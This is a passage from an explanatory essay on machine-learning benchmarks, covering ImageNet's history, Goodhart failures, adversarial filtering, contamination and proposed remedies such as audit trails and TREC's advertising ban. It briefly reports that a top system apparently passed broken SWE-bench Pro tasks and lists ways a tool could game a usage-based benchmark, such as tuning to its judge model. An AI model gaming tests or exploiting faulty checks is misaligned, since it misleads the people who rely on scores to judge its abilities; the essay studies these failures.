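The case for benchmarks depends on the claim that the field would have done worse without them. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson makes this claim in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' answers to common questions. He recalls that neural networks carried a stigma that only a striking result on a benchmark everybody understood could overcome. Without ImageNet, he argues, they might have taken many more years to gain acceptance, or might still not have gained it.

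AlexNet's history supports the first of these possibilities better than the second. Its design dated from 1989. Researchers showed in 2007 that graphics cards could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, and ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled photographs soon afterwards. Once the chips and the data were available, someone would probably have combined them before long. Koch and Peterson mention similar developments on other image datasets and in language processing at the time. The contest probably mattered more for how quickly the rest of the field accepted such a network than for whether anyone built one.

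ImageNet's role is also hard to assess because it was both a contest and the largest collection of labelled images that anyone had been able to train on. A collection of the same size with no leaderboard would have given AlexNet's builders their training data but not their audience. People who praise "the ImageNet benchmark" usually credit the contest with both the data and the audience.

The decades before benchmarks aren't a fair comparison either. Progress was slower then, but computers were also far too weak for the methods that later succeeded. Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture builds knowledge better or worse than open-ended research.

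### Insight or working systems?

Some of the disagreement is about what research is for. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In their speech they compared work on neural networks to alchemy, because people got results by trial and error without knowing why their methods worked. Yann LeCun was furious, but he didn't deny that this was how people worked. He replied that rejecting a method that works because no theory explains it is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

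People on both sides of the debate largely agree about how AI advanced. François Chollet, who created a widely used neural network library, told Koch and Peterson, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering." Nguyen, the mathematician who answered the Fields medallists, has similarly observed that AI became highly capable through repeated attempts to improve performance, without the theory that usually comes before a reliable technology.

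AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, illustrates the disagreement. Finding these shapes in a laboratory is slow and laborious, and physical models could not reliably calculate them. Biologists who need a protein's shape can now get it from AlphaFold, but they learn much less about why the protein folds as it does.

For people who want working systems, the results since 2012 are very strong evidence that the approach succeeded. But builders also need to know why a system won if they want to improve it or use it somewhere new. Researchers credited the algorithm PPO with an advantage that came mostly from unrelated details in its code, so anyone who adopted it for its main idea was copying the wrong thing. *Position* makes a version of this argument when it says that a focus on small records hides what researchers are learning.

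### Who bears the cost?

The competition has harmed people who took no part in it. ImageNet's creators hired online workers to label the photographs, often for less than the minimum wage. The creators have since expressed regret, though a university could not have afforded the project otherwise. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists other problems that Koch attributes to current benchmark practices, including privacy and copyright violations, emotional harm to badly paid data workers, and high energy use.

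It is unclear how much benchmarks contribute to these costs. The costs come from building very large models, which companies have commercial reasons to do whether or not anyone publishes a ranking. Leaderboards that show only accuracy do make the problem worse in one respect, because a team gets no credit for achieving the same score with a tenth of the electricity.

Benchmarks can both help and hinder laboratories with small budgets. One of their original attractions was that a free public dataset lets a small laboratory test its ideas on data it could never have afforded to collect. But getting a high score has become much more expensive. One researcher interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues said that reviewers sometimes ask why a paper didn't use a larger model that no university laboratory could afford to run.

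## Which remedies work against which failure?

A larger test set reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it doesn't help if a model has memorised the answers. Most remedies likewise act on only one or two of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and some interfere with each other.

The remedies for luck (regressional Goodhart) have the best evidence. Researchers can average several runs, add test items or correct the top score with a bootstrap. But in *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

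Adding items also becomes more expensive as systems improve. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, put the cost of detecting the second improvement at two orders of magnitude more test data. That looks too high. The number of items needed is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)/d², where p is the accuracy and d is the difference to detect, so the ratio is

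(0.98 × 0.02 / 0.001²) / (0.80 × 0.20 / 0.01²) = 19,600 / 1,600 ≈ 12

Twelve times as many items is still a lot. Designers can reduce the number needed by using harder items, which is one reason they look for questions that current models get wrong.

### Questions that current models get wrong

Suppose the company with the complaint letters builds a harder test from the 14 letters that system C mislabelled. C scores zero on it by construction. The other systems' scores depend on how far their mistakes overlap with C's, and might look like this:

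| System | Correct on all 100 letters | Correct on C's 14 mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 86 | 0 |
| B | 84 | 4 |
| A | 78 | 8 |

System A now looks best, because the new test leaves out the 16 letters that C labelled correctly and A didn't.

This method is called adversarial filtering, and the model it works against is called the adversary. In a related method, people write new items to fool a model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) did this for natural language inference over three rounds, during which the models became harder to fool. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a website where people write items that a chosen model gets wrong but another person would get right. Both methods make sense as a response to SNLI. A model that has learned that "sleeping" suggests a contradiction will already label most pairs with that cue correctly, so those pairs won't enter the new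 test.

Bowman and Dahl object that these methods reward models for being different rather than better. A developer could climb the leaderboard by avoiding any text the adversary was trained on, because the new model would then make different mistakes, which the test wouldn't catch. The test also omits skills the adversary has mastered, even if the task requires them.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested adversarial filtering with 18 adversaries on four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI.

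1. Train the adversary on part of the training data, and record its internal representation of every item.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these representations, using random parts of the training data, and have them label the test items.
3. Remove the test items that most of the classifiers label correctly.
4. Repeat until a round removes few training items.

Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries made them even harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After the strongest adversary filtered it, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

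The models' rankings on SNLI and MultiNLI depended heavily on which adversary was used for filtering. On two sets of common-sense questions, the rankings also changed with the adversary, though stronger models still tended to rank higher. Models built on the same base as the adversary did especially badly, much as system C did in the example.

Part of this instability is luck. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places in the ranking. A method that removes clues can therefore make regressional Goodhart worse.

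Filtering also kept a disproportionate share of items on which human annotators disagreed. Bowman and Dahl mention an earlier finding that about 20% of the items in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". A model's wrong answer on such an item may only reflect a different interpretation from the annotators'. *Adversarial NLI* also says that ordinary data collection is probably cheaper, because someone has to check the label on each item meant to fool a model.

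### New and private tests

Contamination is a form of causal Goodhart, and the most direct remedy is to test models on items that didn't exist when they were trained. TREC, NIST's series of search evaluations, does this every year. Teams spend a couple of months building their systems with training data. Two to three weeks before the deadline, the organisers release new queries without answers. Assessors, mostly NIST contractors, then judge which documents are relevant, usually by checking the top results from each system. Nobody can train on the official answers, because most of them don't exist until the systems have run.

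Manual assessment costs money every year. In its call for proposals for 2027, TREC (2026) warns that NIST can't predict how much of it NIST will be able to support. One of this year's tasks is meant to find a cheaper method. Teams submit language models that judge relevance, and the organisers rank these models by how well they agree with the human assessors (TREC, *Call for Participation*). If such models replaced the assessors, competitors could start tuning their systems to score well on the models' judgements.

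Secret tests also require a keeper whom people trust. When companies run their own models, as on the Arena, they still see the questions, and the keeper has to trust them not to train on what they see. Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find, too. Several groups were able to discover the clues to the answers in SNLI because anyone could download the dataset and remove the premises.

A new test doesn't correct for the winner's curse if the company also uses it to pick the winner. To remove the effect of luck, the company would have to choose a winner on one new set of letters and measure its accuracy on another. Changing the test also makes scores from different years incomparable, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test.

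New items can also be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A system that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best system must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because their tests accepted wrong solutions or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required.

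### Checking what a test measures

Some tests have poor construct validity, so their scores mislead even before anyone competes for them. Bean and colleagues examined how often designers check construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language model benchmarks, used a language model to narrow the candidates, and had 29 experts assess the remaining 445.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
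| --- | --- |
| Define what they are supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Give some evidence that they measure it | 53.4% |
| Reuse human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compare themselves with other benchmarks of the same thing | 35.2% |
| Include a human score for comparison | 32.4% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Contested ideas such as "harmlessness" accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies made for their own use.

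Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations with checklists. One is to choose items that represent the whole task. AIME, the school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers. Another is to separate the ability being measured from everything else the test requires. GSM8K tests reading comprehension and arithmetic along with reasoning. Its designers gave their own model a calculator but didn't make it part of the benchmark, so later scores depend partly on how people ran the test. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though not of logical reasoning in general.

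Designers can also check validity with statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two conditions from psychological testing. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In the simplest model, each score is

score = loading × ability + error

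where the loading is how strongly that test depends on the shared ability. Suppose two mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.9 across many models, but each also has a correlation of 0.9 with a test of French. Their agreement then shows only that some models are better at everything. This matters for language models because large ones tend to beat small ones on almost any test.

Checks like these can expose an overlooked cause of high scores, as the hypothesis-only test did for SNLI. They can't keep a test valid once developers start to train for it, so someone has to repeat the checks. Bean and colleagues' checklist is a sensible proposal for now. They measured how often designers follow good practice, but not whether benchmarks that follow the checklist predict anything better than other benchmarks do.

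### Audit trails, published entries and a ban on advertising

Other remedies change what people may do with a score. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the designers did about leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, every system would get a second score on that part.

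Scoring systems only on a benchmark's sound tasks can change how they compare. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken, and two systems each pass 80 tasks. One passes 65 of the sound tasks and 15 of the broken ones, while the other passes 55 and 25. On the sound tasks alone, they score 93% and 79%.

Nobody has adopted the whole norm, but developers already disclose some of what it requires. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation next to the SWE-bench Pro score in its announcement of GPT-5.5, and Anthropic included a similar footnote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies reported the scores anyway. OpenAI also published the results of its audits of both SWE-bench versions but not the verdict on each task, so outsiders can't calculate the second score.

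Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one of these, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing what was in it or how anyone had checked it. An audit trail wouldn't prevent contamination, luck or gaming, but it would let readers allow for them. Producing one is laborious. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task in SWE-bench Pro. An audit trail also conflicts with secrecy, because a complete one reveals the test. An outside auditor could avoid most of that conflict by publishing only the second scores.

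Publishing every submission is a remedy for selective reporting, which combines adversarial and regressional Goodhart. A reader who knows that a company entered 27 variants can discount the best one. TREC publishes and archives every result it receives, with the name of the organisation that sent it. Critics asked the Arena to publish every submission and to limit private variants, but it has done neither. Such a rule would still cover only the variants submitted by a company, which can first test hundreds on its own computers.

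TREC's participants sign an agreement that restricts advertising and prohibits press releases about TREC results to national or international media. Comparisons with other systems need tests of statistical significance, and teams may not single out a named rival on an individual test. The program chair receives a copy of anything that quotes the results, and NIST can exclude violators from future conferences. Websites and marketing leaflets may make claims that are accurate and refer readers to the full proceedings, although TREC's guide for newcomers describes the ban on advertising as total.

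TREC (2012) explains that the rule exists because the conference isn't a product test. A company may enter a prototype instead of the system it sells, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another. A team that had to advertise its score would be unwise to do this.

TREC's advertising ban acts on adversarial Goodhart by removing some of the reward for a high score. TREC started in 1991 and companies still take part, so the rule is workable. Whether it reduces gaming is unknown, because nobody has compared TREC with a similar contest that allows advertising. The ban would also be hard to copy, because NIST can exclude a team from next year's queries, but the designers of a public benchmark have no similar way to punish a company that downloads the test and announces its own score.

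### Papers without a record

Researchers would have less reason to chase records if reviewers stopped asking for them. The *Call for Papers* for CLEF, a conference on search and related fields that also hosts shared evaluations, invites rigorous tests of hypotheses whether the results are positive or negative. The reproducibility track at the main recommender systems conference also lets researchers publish without setting a record.

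This also reduces the effect of luck on the literature as a whole. Suppose 20 teams try a useless technique, and each has a 5% chance of getting a convincing improvement by accident. On average one team succeeds. If journals and conferences accept only improvements, readers see one success and none of the 19 failures.

Reviewers also need to be able to judge a paper that has no state-of-the-art result. Some critics want specialists to assign papers to reviewers again, and to choose those reviewers from the authors each paper cites. They answer the objection that conferences are now too large with the example of EMNLP 1999, where one organiser spent about two minutes assigning each paper to a subcommittee. At that pace, 3,000 papers would take 100 hours, or ten hours each for ten people. Reviewing the papers would still take much longer, and cited authors may favour work that resembles their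 own. Before benchmarks, reliance on expert judgement led to feuds between rival schools.

CLEF shows that a conference can accept negative results, but no one has measured how this affects the quality of research. Accepting negative results would do little about commercial leaderboards, because a company doesn't need a reviewer's approval to advertise a chatbot.

### Scores from what people do

A more radical proposal is to rely less on tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that benchmarks feed directly into what models optimise, with no person in between who might ignore an obvious trick. It proposes that AI oversight work through learning and inquiry instead.

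*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ranking but replaces the test questions with real work. It covers AI tools that comment on proposed changes to software, and counts a suggestion as useful if the programmer who proposed the change acts on it. The benchmark collects new cases every day from public projects on GitHub, and has evaluated more than 500,000 of them across 18 tools.

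A language model compares each tool's suggestions with what the programmer did next. Suppose a tool makes ten suggestions and the programmer acts on six. Its precision is 60%. If the programmer fixed 12 problems in total, the tool's recall is 6/12, or 50%. The benchmark's default score combines the two:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1 ≈ 55%

The benchmark has no fixed set of answers to memorise, so contamination is much less of a concern. It also picks up real changes. Five of the eight sudden shifts it detected in tools' scores matched updates that the tools' makers had announced.

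The evidence that it measures quality is weaker. In more than half of the cases, nobody did anything after the tool's review, so the researchers filter most of these out. To check the rest, they compared the ranking of 11 tools with one based on 50 changes in which experts had marked the problems. The two rankings by precision correlated at 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.94). The rankings by F₁, the default score, correlated at −0.05, so the experts' ranking doesn't support using it. Zhang and colleagues had expected some disagreement, because experts list every problem they find while programmers fix the ones they care about.

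They call the benchmark naturally resistant to Goodhart's law, since cheating would mean changing how thousands of programmers behave. But they concede that this resistance isn't absolute, and list five ways to game it:

- deploying a tool mainly in projects that suit it
- tuning it for the language model that does the judging
- flooding reviews with low-effort suggestions
- creating projects in order to lower competitors' scores
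- manipulating results during known measurement periods

The benchmark's defences include a limit on how many cases can come from one author in one project. This doesn't stop a company from tuning its tool towards trivial suggestions that programmers readily accept, which resembles tuning a chatbot for the Arena's voters. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it covers. They disclose this and note that companies that publish benchmarks of such tools consistently rank their own tools first.

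### The remedies compared

In the last column, "tested" means researchers have measured how well the remedy works, and "in use" means an organisation applies it without such a measurement.

| Remedy | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated runs, more items, bootstrap correction | Yes | No | No | No | Tested |
| The Ladder | Limits luck that builds up through feedback | No | No | Limits attacks that use feedback | Proved, and tested on one competition |
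| Items that defeat current models | Removes some clues but can add luck | Partly | No | Can reward being different | Tested, with mixed results |
| New or private tests | No | Only if the new items differ in kind | Yes, against contamination | Partly | In use; fresh copies tested |
| Equal practice for all models | No | No | Yes, for training on similar tasks | Partly | Tested, mostly on base models |
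| Validity checks | Can expose overlooked causes | Partly | No | No | Some checks tested; the checklist only proposed |
| Audit trail | Discloses uncertainty | Discloses faulty items | Discloses leaks | Partly | Proposed |
| Publishing every submission | Shows how many attempts there were | No | No | Yes, for submitted variants | In use at TREC |
| Limits on private variants | Reduces selection for luck | No | No | Partly | Proposed |
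| Ban on advertising | No | No | No | Reduces the reward | In use at TREC |
| Reviewing that requires no record | Makes failures visible | No | No | Reduces the reward for researchers | In use at CLEF |
| Scores from observed use | No | Partly | Yes, against memorised answers | Partly | Tested for code review only |
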